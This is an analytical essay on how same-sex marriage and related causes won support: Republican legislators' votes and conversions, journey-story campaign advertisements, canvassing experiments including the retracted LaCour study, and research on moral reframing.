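Saland's defeat is easier to trace to the marriage vote. The Advocate's *New York Republican Who Backed Marriage Equality Stands Down* (2012) attributes his loss of the Conservative ballot line to that vote. Neil Di Carlo, whom Saland had beaten in the primary, ran on that line in November and won 17,300 votes, more than eight times the margin by which Saland lost to the Democrat.

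The other two cases are less clear. Alesi believed he had lost the support of local party leaders because of his vote, but he had also embarrassed himself by suing a couple after he broke his leg while trespassing in their unfinished house. Grisanti won re-election in 2012 in a heavily Democratic district. By the time he lost in 2014, he had also voted for a controversial gun control law.

Two to five years after the vote, Cuomo appointed Alesi, Grisanti and Saland to state posts. The appointments do not prove a bargain, but they show that a governor can make switching less damaging to a legislator's career in ways that donors cannot.

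Punishing the four did not reverse the law. Belonsky (2012), in *NY GOP Senator's Loss Has Party Infighting About Gay Nup Support*, quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that two of the three seats that changed hands in 2012 went to Democrats who supported same-sex marriage. A former aide to a Republican governor told Newsday that the primaries would have "a chilling effect across the country". Yet in April 2013 all five Republicans in the Rhode Island Senate voted for same-sex marriage. Their votes were not needed, so the donors and campaigners had less reason to press them.

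### Conversions in Washington

Ken Mehlman managed George W. Bush's re-election campaign in 2004 and then chaired the Republican National Committee until 2007, while the party promoted several measures against gay rights. In August 2010 he announced that he was gay, partly so that he could campaign for same-sex marriage, according to Democracy Now!'s *Ex-RNC Chair Reveals He's Gay* (2010). Some gay bloggers refused to forgive him. Although he was not a legislator, he knew people who could vote on the issue. In the Columbia Journalism Review, a Democratic operative hoped that Mehlman would convince politicians that supporting the cause was "not going to cost you politically". Within a year he was lobbying Republican senators in New York, two of whom lost their seats at the next election.

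In February 2013 Mehlman organised a brief in which more than a hundred Republicans urged the Supreme Court to strike down Proposition 8. They argued that marriage promotes stable families and that conservatives should want the government to respect personal liberty. The signatories included former governors, former Bush administration officials and Grisanti, but only two sitting members of Congress, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Richard Hanna. The Court decided the case on standing and never reached the brief's argument. Like the signatories of Right on Crime's statement of principles, these Republicans were vouching for a cause, but most of them no longer had to face Republican primary voters, which made their support less reassuring to politicians who did.

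Rob Portman announced his change of mind two weeks later. He had voted for the Defense of Marriage Act as a congressman in 1996, according to MPR News' *GOP Sen. Portman of Ohio now supports same-sex marriage* (2013). Mark Kirk of Illinois followed on 2 April. He had recently returned to the Senate after a stroke, and said he had come back with more respect for others and a sense that life was short. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska became the third sitting Republican senator to declare support, on 19 June. She described a lunch with a same-sex couple from a military family who had adopted four siblings.

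### Leading the party, following the state

All of these Republicans were well ahead of their party's voters. *2013 Winning Essay by Jamie Baer* (2013) cites a 2012 CNN/ORC poll in which 23 per cent of Republicans favoured legal same-sex marriage. But most of these officeholders were not ahead of the wider public in their states.

- In New York, 58 per cent of the public supported same-sex marriage by the time of the Senate vote, according to Solomon.
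- Ohio was almost evenly divided when Portman spoke.
- The Illinois Senate had already passed a marriage bill in February 2013, seven weeks before Kirk's announcement.
- Alaskans had banned same-sex marriage in 1998 with 68 per cent of the vote. Opinion had softened since, but Murkowski still took more of a risk with her state than Kirk did with his.

Mehlman announced his support first, when Gallup's most recent poll showed 44 per cent of Americans in favour, but he had no constituents to offend. About a dozen Democratic senators announced their support in the weeks after Portman did, so Kirk and Murkowski were not alone.

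Republican voters showed little sign of following any of them at the time. Gallup found 28 per cent of Republicans in favour of same-sex marriage in 2010 and 30 per cent in 2014, although the New York vote, the brief and all four conversions in Washington happened between May 2010 and May 2014. Support might have fallen without these politicians, but if they had strongly influenced Republican voters, it should have risen more. Portman lost some approval among Ohio Republicans, and no published study seems to have isolated the effect of his announcement, or of the others, on Republicans' views of same-sex marriage.

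### Contact, protection or a changed electorate

Politicians usually said that personal contact had changed their minds. Portman cited his son, and Murkowski cited her lunch guests. In New York, Solomon's coalition arranged for every senator on its list to meet same-sex couples and their families, and he says the conversations had profound effects. He was describing his own campaign, but his claim fits what several legislators said about themselves.

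Contact does not explain the timing, however. Portman's son came out to him in 2011, but Portman waited two years to change his public position, and in that time he was a possible running mate for Mitt Romney. The Daily Beast's *Will Portman, Son of Sen. Rob Portman, on Gay Marriage* discusses a passage in which his son wrote about the possibility that his sexuality would become an issue in that campaign. Portman may have needed the time to think, but a public switch was also much safer in 2013, after the election.

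Changes in the electorate explain the timing better, and they also help explain who switched. Kirk represented a Democratic state. Grisanti had been a registered Democrat until shortly after his election in 2010, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans in his district by almost five to one. Murkowski lost her party's primary in 2010 but won as a write-in candidate with help from Democrats and independents. This explanation fits McDonald poorly, because his district leaned Republican and he had a lot to lose.

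The donors matter most in cases like his. A changed electorate protects a politician in a general election but not in a party primary, and the donors' money was meant to help him survive the primary. It could pay for advertising but could not change who was allowed to vote. Saland entered the last month of his primary with about $600,000, against less than $21,000 for Di Carlo, and won by 107 votes. The money may have made the difference in that primary, but it was not enough to save McDonald.

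### The Respect for Marriage Act

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion, and Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the Court should reconsider *Obergefell* too. Democrats responded with the Respect for Marriage Act. It repealed what was left of the Defense of Marriage Act and required the federal government and every state to recognise marriages that were valid where they took place. If the Court overturned *Obergefell*, states could stop marrying same-sex couples but would still have to recognise same-sex marriages performed elsewhere.

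The House passed the bill in July by 267 votes to 157. Forty-seven Republicans voted in favour, though Democrats had enough votes to pass it alone. In the Senate, Democrats had 50 votes and needed ten Republicans to join them, because ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 of the 100 votes.

Tammy Baldwin, the Democrat leading the negotiations, postponed the vote until after the November elections to make it easier for Republicans to support the bill. On 16 November the Senate voted 62 to 37 to take up the bill, with twelve Republicans in favour, two more than necessary. When it voted to end debate on the final text on 28 November, one Democrat was absent, so the bill needed eleven Republicans and again got twelve, leaving one vote to spare, as in New York. The Senate then passed it by 61 votes to 36.

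Baldwin, Portman, Susan Collins, Thom Tillis and Kyrsten Sinema had written a religious-liberty amendment to win those votes. It let non-profit religious organisations refuse services for weddings, in terms much like New York's, and stated that the act would not affect any group's tax-exempt status. It also ruled out federal recognition of polygamous marriages. The amendment took little away from same-sex couples, since the Constitution already protected clergy who declined to marry them and the bill imposed duties on governments, not private businesses. In return, the bill gained the support of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which made voting for it somewhat safer politically for senators from religious states. Senator Mike Lee proposed an amendment with broader protection for people and groups that opposed same-sex marriage, but it failed.

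The concessions did not increase Republican support in the House. The amended bill passed there in December by 258 votes to 169, with 39 Republicans in favor, eight fewer than in July. In the Senate, where Republican votes were needed, the amendment seems to have helped win them, though some of the twelve Republicans who voted yes might have done so without it.

Public opinion had changed as well. Gallup found 55 per cent of Republicans in favour of same-sex marriage in both 2021 and 2022, before support fell again. Few of the twelve were taking an immediate electoral risk. Portman and two others were about to retire, and only Romney among the other nine held a seat up for election within two years. The North Carolina Republican Party censured Tillis in June 2023, partly for supporting the act.

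Portman and Murkowski, who had announced their support in 2013 without tying it to any bill, were both among the twelve. Kirk had lost his seat in 2016 to Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, who also voted yes.

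## Journey stories in the marriage campaigns

In New York, four Republican senators could supply the votes a marriage bill still lacked. A ballot measure needs a majority of voters, and campaigners for same-sex marriage kept losing these contests. A year after the campaigners lost in California, voters in Maine repealed their state's new marriage law by 53 per cent to 47. The campaigners then changed their message and how they delivered it. By 2012, many of their advertisements told journey stories, in which someone describes moving from opposition or doubt to support.

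### What went wrong in California and Maine

According to Freedom to Marry's *Persuasion Through Values-Based Conversations*, some leaders and funders of the movement had come to believe that persuading voters one at a time was impossible or would take far too long. So canvassers in California in 2008 had only a few lines for persuading voters, one of which began "regardless of how you feel about gay people". The 2009 campaign in Maine followed a script even more closely and focused on finding existing supporters and getting them to vote.

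Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, polled 602 Maine voters just after the defeat. *Moving the Middle on Marriage* (Erickson and Kessler, 2010) focused on "the middle", the 47 per cent who wanted some legal recognition for gay couples but not marriage. Since 39 per cent supported marriage outright, the campaign needed a little under a quarter of the middle to win, but got about a fifth.

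The campaign's main argument had been equality. Only 32 per cent of voters in the middle agreed that "separate is not equal", and only 22 per cent thought that denying gay couples marriage was discrimination. 55 per cent said gay couples were trying to change marriage rather than join it. Many voters thought of marriage as a lifelong promise, and Erickson and Kessler concluded that an argument based on legal rights sounded to these voters like an argument for something other than marriage.

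They contrasted Maine with Washington State, where the equality argument had just helped save a domestic partnership law. That comparison is partly circular, because they had defined the middle as people who favoured recognition but not marriage. Such people would probably vote for partnerships and against marriage whatever the campaign said.

A national poll of 1,000 likely voters in July 2011 gave better evidence of the misunderstanding. In *Commitment*, Erickson (2011) reports the reasons people gave for couples marrying.

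| Main reason for marrying | "Couples like you" | Gay couples |
|---|---|---|
| To acknowledge love and commitment publicly | 58% | 38% |
| For rights and benefits | 22% | 38% |

More than three-fifths of people who thought gay couples wanted to marry for rights and benefits were uncomfortable with letting them marry, while more than three-fifths of those who thought the couples wanted commitment were comfortable with it. Erickson inferred that persuading the first group that couples wanted commitment would make them more comfortable with same-sex marriage. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already dislike an idea tend to assume that its supporters have poor motives.

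According to Towleroad, Freedom to Marry reached the same conclusion from its own review of more than 85 data sets and advised campaigns to talk about love and commitment.

### Permission to change one's mind

Third Way also tested a short speech by an invented man called Bill Stevens. BuzzFeed News' *How Marriage Equality Supporters Beat The "Princess" Ad* (2012) printed it in full. Stevens says he grew up believing marriage was between a man and a woman. He came to think people are born gay, thought about his own wedding vows, and understood why gay couples would want to make them too. He also says his children learn their values from him and his wife. That line was a response to the most effective advertisement for Proposition 8, in which a girl comes home from school and says she can marry a princess.

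A typical journey story has four parts: an initial doubt, a person or event that disturbs it, a conflict between values, and a resolution. Speakers followed this pattern loosely.

| Speaker | Starting point | What prompted the change | Conflict | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Kim Canny, Minnesota | Had hardly thought about it | Lesbian neighbours with an adopted son | Catholic and Republican ties against the message a ban would send their children | Government should not impose one definition of marriage |
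| Stacey Fitts, Maine | Voted against same-sex marriage in 2009 | Talks with gay people he knew and with his family | None stated | Two people who love each other should be free to marry |
| Barack Obama | Said that his faith reserved marriage for a man and a woman | His staff, soldiers and his daughters' friends | Christian tradition against the Golden Rule | Same-sex couples should be able to marry |

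John and Kim Canny appeared in the first advertisement against a proposed ban on same-sex marriage in Minnesota's constitution. The campaign spent nearly $500,000 on the 30-second spot, according to the Star Tribune. MPR News' *Group against marriage amendment airs first ad* (2012) reported that the campaign identified the Cannys as Catholics and Republicans, and that John said he "didn't really think a lot about same sex marriage". Kim said that the couple who lived nearby had "taught all of us in our little suburban world".

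A month later, Canny and Canny (2012) gave a fuller account in *What if government tried to tell your son or daughter whom not to marry*. They called the amendment "too much government intrusion", an example of moral reframing, or arguing from values the audience already holds. They told readers that it was "OK to give this amendment a second look". They were also asking for less than campaigners in the other states. Minnesota law already banned same-sex marriage and would still do so if the amendment failed, so a hesitant Catholic could vote no without endorsing same-sex marriage.

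The Cannys were unlikely allies but not quite converts, because they had never held a firm opposing view. Fitts, a Republican state representative, was a convert whose earlier opposition was on record. "I voted against same-sex marriage in 2009, but I changed my mind," he said in a statement carried by the ACLU of Maine. He also told his story in a television advertisement.

Not every successful advertisement was a journey story. One of the best known showed four generations of Maine's Gardner family around a kitchen table. The grandfather, a Catholic veteran of the Second World War, said, "Marriage is too precious a thing not to share," according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Funding Research for Advocacy*. He and his wife talked about their 59 years of marriage and what they wanted for their granddaughter, not about having changed their minds.

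Third Way's numbers give little reason to think that a convert was essential. In the 2011 poll, 60 per cent found a short version of the Stevens speech convincing, and 61 per cent were convinced by a message about commitment with no named speaker. Among people who would accept same-sex marriage but not like it, 72 per cent found the Stevens speech convincing and 80 per cent the commitment message. But the two texts differed in other ways too. Stevens said that people are born gay, and only about half of the middle in Maine had agreed with that.

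Erickson thought that the convert's main use was to give people permission to reconsider. One participant in the research said that the speech "makes me feel more confident in my decision". That benefit is plausible for people who have already begun to change their minds, but asking whether a message is convincing would not measure it well.

### The argument over who should appear

In six of the seven advertisements broadcast in the four states by late September 2012, only straight people discussed the issue, according to Bangor Daily News' *What's missing from pro-gay marriage TV ads* (2012). The Cannys' neighbours appeared briefly and did not speak. Wayne Besen, who ran a gay-rights group, objected that people would never become comfortable with gay couples they did not see. The activist Bil Browning called one of the advertisements "a heterosexual snoozefest" and pointed out that the strategy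 had not yet won a campaign.

Matt McTighe, who managed the Maine campaign, replied that he was gay himself and that an advertisement that met his emotional needs would not necessarily change a typical voter's mind. Richard Carlbom, his counterpart in Minnesota, said the best way to encourage people on a journey was to show them others who had taken it.

Browning was right that straight messengers were nothing new. Campaigners had relied on them in California in 2008, and in 2009 a Catholic grandmother had spoken in Maine with her gay son beside her. The 2012 campaigns added an emphasis on commitment and speakers who admitted they had changed their minds. Critics could also have cited Third Way's finding that Maine voters who had discussed marriage with a gay person backed same-sex marriage by 63 per cent to 37, though these voters were probably more sympathetic to begin with.

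### The results in 2012

On 6 November campaigners won all four votes. Maine approved same-sex marriage by 53 per cent to 47 and Maryland by 52 to 48, while Minnesota rejected its amendment by 51 to 48. Washington voters upheld their state's marriage law with 53.7 per cent, according to HistoryLink. Voters in 32 states had previously sided with opponents of same-sex marriage, according to PBS NewsHour's *Ballot Measures Have Historical Results on Same-Sex Marriage and Legal Marijuana* (2012).

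Third Way had briefed the campaigns early, and the managers in Washington and Minnesota both told BuzzFeed News that its research had helped them. Third Way's *Marriage for Gay Couples* links the think tank's message directly to the four wins. BuzzFeed News listed other changes since 2008, including more money, better organisation and Obama's support.

Maine offers the best test of the new message because it voted on the same question twice. Support there rose by six points between 2009 and 2012. In the national polls that Paul Smith cited when he assessed the Proposition 8 lawsuit, support rose by nine points in the four years to 2012, or almost seven points every three years. Maine therefore moved no faster than the country. The new message could still have kept soft supporters from changing their minds when the opposing advertisements began, as some may have done in earlier campaigns.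 The 2012 electorate was also different, since a presidential election draws people who skip votes in odd-numbered years.

### Obama's account

Obama announced his support in May 2012 by telling a journey story. He told Robin Roberts that he had thought about staff members "in incredibly committed monogamous relationships" who were raising children, and about gay soldiers who could not marry. His daughters had friends with same-sex parents, and it "wouldn't dawn on them" that anyone should treat those parents differently. He also cited the Golden Rule, according to ABC News' *Obama* (2012). In 2004 he had used his Christianity to explain why he opposed same-sex marriage.

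Six months earlier, Ken Mehlman, George W. Bush's former campaign manager, had sent Obama's aide David Plouffe suggested wording for the announcement, according to Talking Points Memo's *Obama Turned To Former Bush Official, RNC Chair Before Gay Marriage Announcement*. Mehlman recommended a television interview with a female host and said Obama should describe a family conversation and mention his daughters. Obama did all of this.

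That same week, Third Way published advice for other politicians, titled *How to Change Your Public Position on Marriage*. Third Way said that a sincere account of the people and experiences behind a switch could protect a politician from the charge of flip-flopping. It also warned new supporters not to belittle people who still held the view they had just given up.

Obama's former strategist David Axelrod later wrote that Obama had favoured same-sex marriage all along and had hidden it in 2008 on the advice of Axelrod and others, who feared losing support in black churches. Miller (2015), in *Axelrod*, quotes a 1996 questionnaire in which Obama, then running for the Illinois Senate, said he favoured legalising such marriages. Obama did not really contradict Axelrod's account when he answered that Axelrod was "mixing up my personal feelings with my position" (CBN News, *Axelrod*).

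If Axelrod is right, Obama's conversations with his staff and daughters may have happened, but they did not change his mind. That weakens the story as evidence, because a convert's testimony is informative only if he once believed the opposite. Rob Portman's account of changing his mind because of his gay son is less open to this doubt, since nobody has produced an earlier statement in which Portman supported same-sex marriage.

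### Longer conversations

Campaigners also tried to persuade people in person. Three months after Proposition 8 passed, volunteers in southern California began knocking on doors to ask people how they had voted and why. Maine's campaign developed this into a method in which canvassers asked what marriage meant to the voter, looked for the worry behind any objection and offered a personal story in return. They aimed to have the voter do two-thirds of the talking.

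The campaign held 172,096 such conversations with about 125,000 people, at the door or by phone, in the eighteen months before the 2012 vote. Freedom to Marry says that support in Maine had risen by 4 per cent before television advertising started. The conversations probably did not cause all of that rise, because four points of Maine's roughly one million adults would be about 40,000 people, a third of everyone the campaign talked to. In California, volunteers' own records suggested that only about one in eight undecided or opposed voters became supporters, and that figure may be too high because people may tell a friendly visitor what the visitor hopes to hear.

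The method also took a lot of volunteers' time. A volunteer in Maine typically had four conversations in a door-knocking shift, and only about two of them were with voters who were unsure. So campaigners badly wanted an independent test of the method.

### The study that Science retracted

*When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), published in *Science* in December 2014, described an experiment in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers talked to 972 voters about same-sex marriage. Both groups appeared to change minds at first. The straight canvassers' effect faded within weeks, but the gay canvassers' effect lasted at least nine months, according to the Associated Press (2015). If correct, this striking result meant that the speaker's identity mattered enormously and that campaigns had been wrong to keep gay people in the background.

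Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and set out to extend it. In LaCour's data, more than 12 per cent of the voters he invited had joined his survey, and nearly 90 per cent of those had stayed in it. When Broockman and Kalla launched a pilot in May 2015, far fewer people responded. They called the survey firm they thought LaCour had used to ask how it had recruited and kept so many voters. The firm had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for, and said it could not have done much of the work described.

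They went back to the data with Peter Aronow, a statistician at Yale, and the three described eight problems in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015). The most telling concerned a question on which people rated their feelings towards gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100.

- The starting answers, supposedly from Los Angeles County, matched those in an existing national survey. At every point on the scale, the share of people at or below that rating was the same in both to within one percentage point. Even the Californians in the national survey differed from LaCour's sample by as much as six points.
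- People's later answers looked like their first answers plus random noise. The changes formed a perfect bell curve, and not one of thousands of respondents departed from it in any meaningful way.
- Voters whom canvassers had reached started with the same attitudes as voters they had missed. In real canvassing, people who answer the door usually differ from those who don't.

Anyone could produce nearly identical data by adding random numbers to the national survey. Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was proof, but that the irregularities together made it doubtful that LaCour had collected the data as he described.

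Donald Green, the senior author, asked *Science* to withdraw the paper, and it did so on 28 May. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) based the decision on two established facts: LaCour had not paid participants as he claimed, and his statement about who funded the work was false. He had also failed to produce the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

The retraction removed the evidence that gay canvassers have a more lasting effect, but it did not show that they don't. Freedom to Marry overstated the evidence when it responded that only one study was flawed and that the approach had been "proven again and again". The main evidence for the approach at the time was the volunteers' records and a test in Maine that measured changes of "as much as" 12.2 per cent on an index of support.

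### A real experiment in Miami

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own study, on prejudice against transgender people. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against them, and local activists feared a backlash, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. In June 2015, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters. They talked with a random half about transgender people and, for comparison, with the others about recycling.

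The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. The Christian Science Monitor's *In-depth conversation can reduce anti-transgender prejudice, researchers say* describes how canvassers asked voters to recall a time they were treated unfairly for being different. The voters could then use that memory to imagine what transgender people go through. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found in *Durably reducing transphobia* that prejudice fell and stayed lower for at least three months. The fall was larger than the average decline in Americans' hostility to gay people between 1998 and 2012. Support for the anti-discrimination law also rose, even after voters heard arguments against it.

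Transgender and non-transgender canvassers were both effective. This contradicts the pattern in LaCour's invented data, though an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference between them. The experiment tested a ten-minute conversation with a trained canvasser, so it cannot show how well a 30-second advertisement works.

### Separating the story from the argument and the speaker

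The Miami conversations combined several techniques. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places, that began to separate the techniques' effects. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers only presented arguments. Others presented the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories and nonjudgmental listening reduced hostility for at least four months.

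The effect was real but small, at about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. The first experiment combined the stories with non-judgemental listening, so it could not show which of them caused the effect. Kalla and Broockman's later research found the clearest evidence for the effect of hearing about the experiences of someone from the group concerned. In a marriage campaign, that would be the gay couple's story, but the Cannys' advertisement gave most of its time to the neighbours who had changed their minds.

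A separate experiment tested whether an advocate is more persuasive when he describes changing his mind. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, once destroyed genetically modified crops and later defended them in a widely reported speech. In 2019 Benjamin Lyons and three colleagues showed clips of him to more than 650 American adults. Some heard him argue for the crops, and others heard him explain that he used to oppose them. The conversion message was more persuasive.

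Lyons and his colleagues compared two explanations. Listeners might have found Lynas more trustworthy because he had something to lose by admitting a mistake in public. Or they might have found his case stronger, perhaps because a convert has to explain why he abandoned the opposing arguments. The results favoured the second explanation. This is evidence against the theory that people believe surprising speakers mainly because they seem to have no ulterior motive, but it does not refute it. The researchers measured how strong people thought the argument was but did not vary its strength, and people may rate an argument more highly because they trust the speaker.

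Lynas was also the speaker in every clip, so the experiment tested the effect of his admitting that he had changed his mind, not the effect of his being an environmentalist. To learn whether it helped that the Cannys were Catholic and Republican, the Minnesota campaign would have had to compare them with a couple who told the same story but were neither.

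## Translating a cause into the opposing camp's values

John and Kim Canny, the Catholic Republicans in Minnesota's television advertisement, objected to a marriage ban as government intrusion, an argument that Republicans more often make about taxes. A campaign can try this kind of moral reframing without an unlikely ally.

An advocate first finds out which values the audience holds, then looks for a true reason, based on one of those values, to support the policy, and states it in words the audience would use. Researchers often take their list of values from moral foundations theory, which describes five: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In surveys, liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

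Few people reframe their arguments in the other side's values without prompting. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered successful writers a chance to win $50. Only 8 of the 93 appealed to the conservative values of loyalty, authority or purity. Another 32 contradicted those values, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Conservatives did no better when they wrote to liberals about making English the official language.

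### Three conservative arguments

Andrew Sullivan made a conservative case for same-sex marriage in *Here Comes The Groom*, published in The New Republic in 1989. Kinsley (2004), who was then at the magazine, recalled that conservatives were already arguing in debates about poverty that marriage civilises men. Sullivan applied the same reasoning to gay men. He wrote that marriage gave people stability and responsibilities, and asked why society would not "coax gays into traditional values".

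Theodore Olson (2010) made this argument in his *Newsweek* essay, *The Conservative Case for Gay Marriage*. He called marriage a building block of the nation and said it makes people think beyond their own needs. He concluded that gay couples' wish to marry was "evidence that conservative ideals enjoy widespread acceptance". This was a good answer to the Maine voters who thought gay couples were trying to change marriage rather than join it.

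Most of the essay, however, is about equality. Olson quoted the Declaration of Independence and Abraham Lincoln, which made equality sound like a patriotic tradition, and he reviewed the court rulings that supported his lawsuit. He also rejected religious teachings that condemn homosexuality. Feinberg and Willer's coders would probably have marked the essay as appealing to both liberal and conservative values and also contradicting conservative ones.

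Right on Crime's *Statement of Principles* is a more thorough translation. Its signatories' names reassured nervous Republican legislators. They treated prisons as a government programme that had escaped scrutiny, and said prison spending was growing faster than anything else in state budgets except Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They argued that conservatives should therefore be "tough on criminal justice spending" as well as on crime. They did not mention race or explicitly ask for shorter sentences. They called victims "consumers" of the justice system and wanted courts to give priority to a victim's idea of justice, which could mean a longer sentence.

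Marc Levin made this argument to conservative readers in Townhall's *Cutting Crime. Cutting Costs. Reinforcing Conservatism* (2011), writing that politicians who had just promised to examine spending on schools, health care and pensions should examine prisons too. Conservatives used much the same language in The Marshall Project's *Dear President Trump* (2017), which warned that government agencies naturally grow larger and less efficient.

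David Cameron, then the British prime minister, made a conservative case for gay marriage in a few lines of his 2011 speech to the Conservative Party conference, *Leadership for a better Britain*. He first praised marriage for giving children stability and promised to recognise it in the tax system. He then reminded members that they had once applauded him for valuing commitment between two men or two women, and announced a consultation on gay marriage. He granted that the issue was about equality but said it was also about commitment. He supported gay marriage "because I'm a Conservative", he said, since Conservatives believe that vows make society stronger.

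The hall applauded, according to The Independent, but Cameron had hardly developed the argument. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The conservative case for gay marriage* (2012), nobody on the right had explained convincingly what he meant until the think tank Policy Exchange published a report in July 2012. When the House of Commons first voted on the bill in February 2013, more Conservative MPs opposed it than supported it, and it passed with the votes of other parties.

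### Testing the arguments

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) first studied the messages environmentalists already used. Coders rated 51 videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and found that harm and care were the most common moral themes in both. Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 people to read about the harm humans do to nature, about pollution and contamination, or about the history of neckties. The contamination message came with pictures of a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of rubbish.

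Among more conservative readers, those who read the contamination message scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of environmental concern than those who read the harm message, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. They were also more likely to believe in global warming. Liberals' environmental concern did not differ significantly between the messages.

Four experiments in the 2015 paper tested other policies. The table shows how much more support the reframed message produced among readers on the side that usually opposes the policy. All scales ran from 1 to 5.

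| Policy | People in the study | Reframed reason | Compared with | Extra support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's health care law | 258 | Uninsured people mean more disease (purity) | Health care as a right | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | 306 | The military helps poor people to advance (fairness) | National unity and strength | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Gay couples are patriotic (loyalty) | Equal treatment | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
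| Same-sex marriage | The same 261 | Gay couples are patriotic (loyalty) | An article about skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as official language | 278 | Immigrants would face less discrimination (fairness) | An article about neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

In the marriage experiment, volunteers from a university's alumni each read an article of about 280 words. One version described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans", another said that all citizens deserve equal treatment, and a third was about skiing. Conservatives who read the equality article supported same-sex marriage no more than those who read about skiing. This suggests that the usual argument was failing to persuade them rather than putting them off. Liberals who read the patriotic article supported same-sex marriage 0.44 points less than those who read the equality article, but neither group differed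 significantly from liberals who read about skiing.

The "conservatives" in these results were fairly moderate. The samples leaned liberal, and Feinberg and Willer estimated effects for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. On a seven-point scale where 4 means moderate, that person would score about 4.9 in the marriage experiment and about 4.4 in the environmental one. The researchers asked for opinions straight after the reading and did not test whether the effects lasted or survived counterarguments.

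A campaign cannot always use a message that worked in an experiment. The purity message for universal health care, for example, associated uninsured people with dirt and infection, and many supporters of the policy would refuse to describe them that way.

Writing a good translation also takes skill. When Feinberg and Willer showed 339 conservatives arguments that ordinary liberals had written, the few that appealed to conservative values worked no better than the rest. *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention* (Selterman, Welker and Duong, 2025) found that training makes people more accurate at reframing.

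### Candidates and conversations

In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg tested the method on the 2016 presidential election. Some readers saw a message accusing Donald Trump of disloyalty to his country, including avoiding the draft during the Vietnam War, while others saw one accusing him of discriminating against Muslims. Conservatives who read about disloyalty rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100, compared with 75 among those who read about discrimination.

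That difference of 19 points is large, but only 85 of the 397 participants were conservatives, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 32. No group read a neutral message, so the difference may have arisen because the accusation of discrimination raised support for Trump, not because the accusation of disloyalty lowered it. The messages also contained different facts, and a conservative might care more about the draft than about Muslims' rights whatever moral language the writer used. In a second experiment, liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after reading that she was unfair than after reading that she was disloyal.

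A canvasser can ask voters about their values instead of guessing from their politics. Kalla, Levine and Broockman tested this in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a field experiment with 52 Planned Parenthood canvassers and 1,034 voters in northern New England. The canvassers listened for each voter's moral values and fitted their case for abortion rights to them. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on policy. An earlier study of long conversations had found no effect on abortion attitudes. Interest in taking action can also rise among people who already agree, so an increase doesn't by itself show that voters changed their minds.

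Newer research casts doubt on guessing people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people. Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages fitted to a person's top value modestly increased concern about the climate and support for climate policy, but messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaign that sends every Republican an appeal to purity could therefore lose some of them.

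This finding fits an older criticism of moral foundations theory. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* points out that researchers find conservatives more concerned with purity when they ask about blasphemy and sex, but might find the opposite if they asked about organic food. It cites work in which only 12 per cent of comparisons showed a significant difference between liberals and conservatives.

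Reviews of the wider literature support a limited version of the method. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review, found that moral appeals can work, particularly when they match the audience's values, but that some backfired and non-moral appeals sometimes did as well or better. Joyal-Desmarais concluded from a meta-analysis that messages have larger effects when they both match the audience's motives and avoid clashing with them. By that standard, Olson weakened his appeal to religious conservatives when he told them which of their teachings he rejected. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026) reports mixed evidence that moral appeals change behaviour, as opposed to opinions.

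### Separating the speaker from the argument

Olson was a conservative making a conservative argument, so we can't tell from his essay whether the speaker or the argument mattered. Researchers could find out by pairing each of two arguments with each of two speakers and randomly giving every reader one of the four combinations. Suppose support for same-sex marriage among conservative readers came out as follows (the numbers are invented).

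| | Equality argument | Patriotic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal speaker | 30% | 34% |
| Conservative speaker | 36% | 46% |

In the full table, replacing the liberal speaker with a conservative adds 6 points to the equality argument and 12 to the patriotic one. Replacing the equality argument with the patriotic one adds 4 points for the liberal and 10 for the conservative. In this example, each change makes the other more effective, so a campaign would gain most by making both. Someone who compared only a liberal speaking about equality with a conservative speaking about patriotism would find a 16-point difference and might wrongly credit all of it to the unlikely ally.

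None of the experiments described above tested all four combinations of argument and speaker. Feinberg and Willer varied the argument but named no author, and they acknowledged that conservatives who read the contamination argument may have assumed a fellow conservative wrote it. If so, some of the effect came from the imagined speaker. The Planned Parenthood canvass is better evidence that tailored arguments can work without an unlikely ally, because the canvassers represented an organisation with a well-known position.

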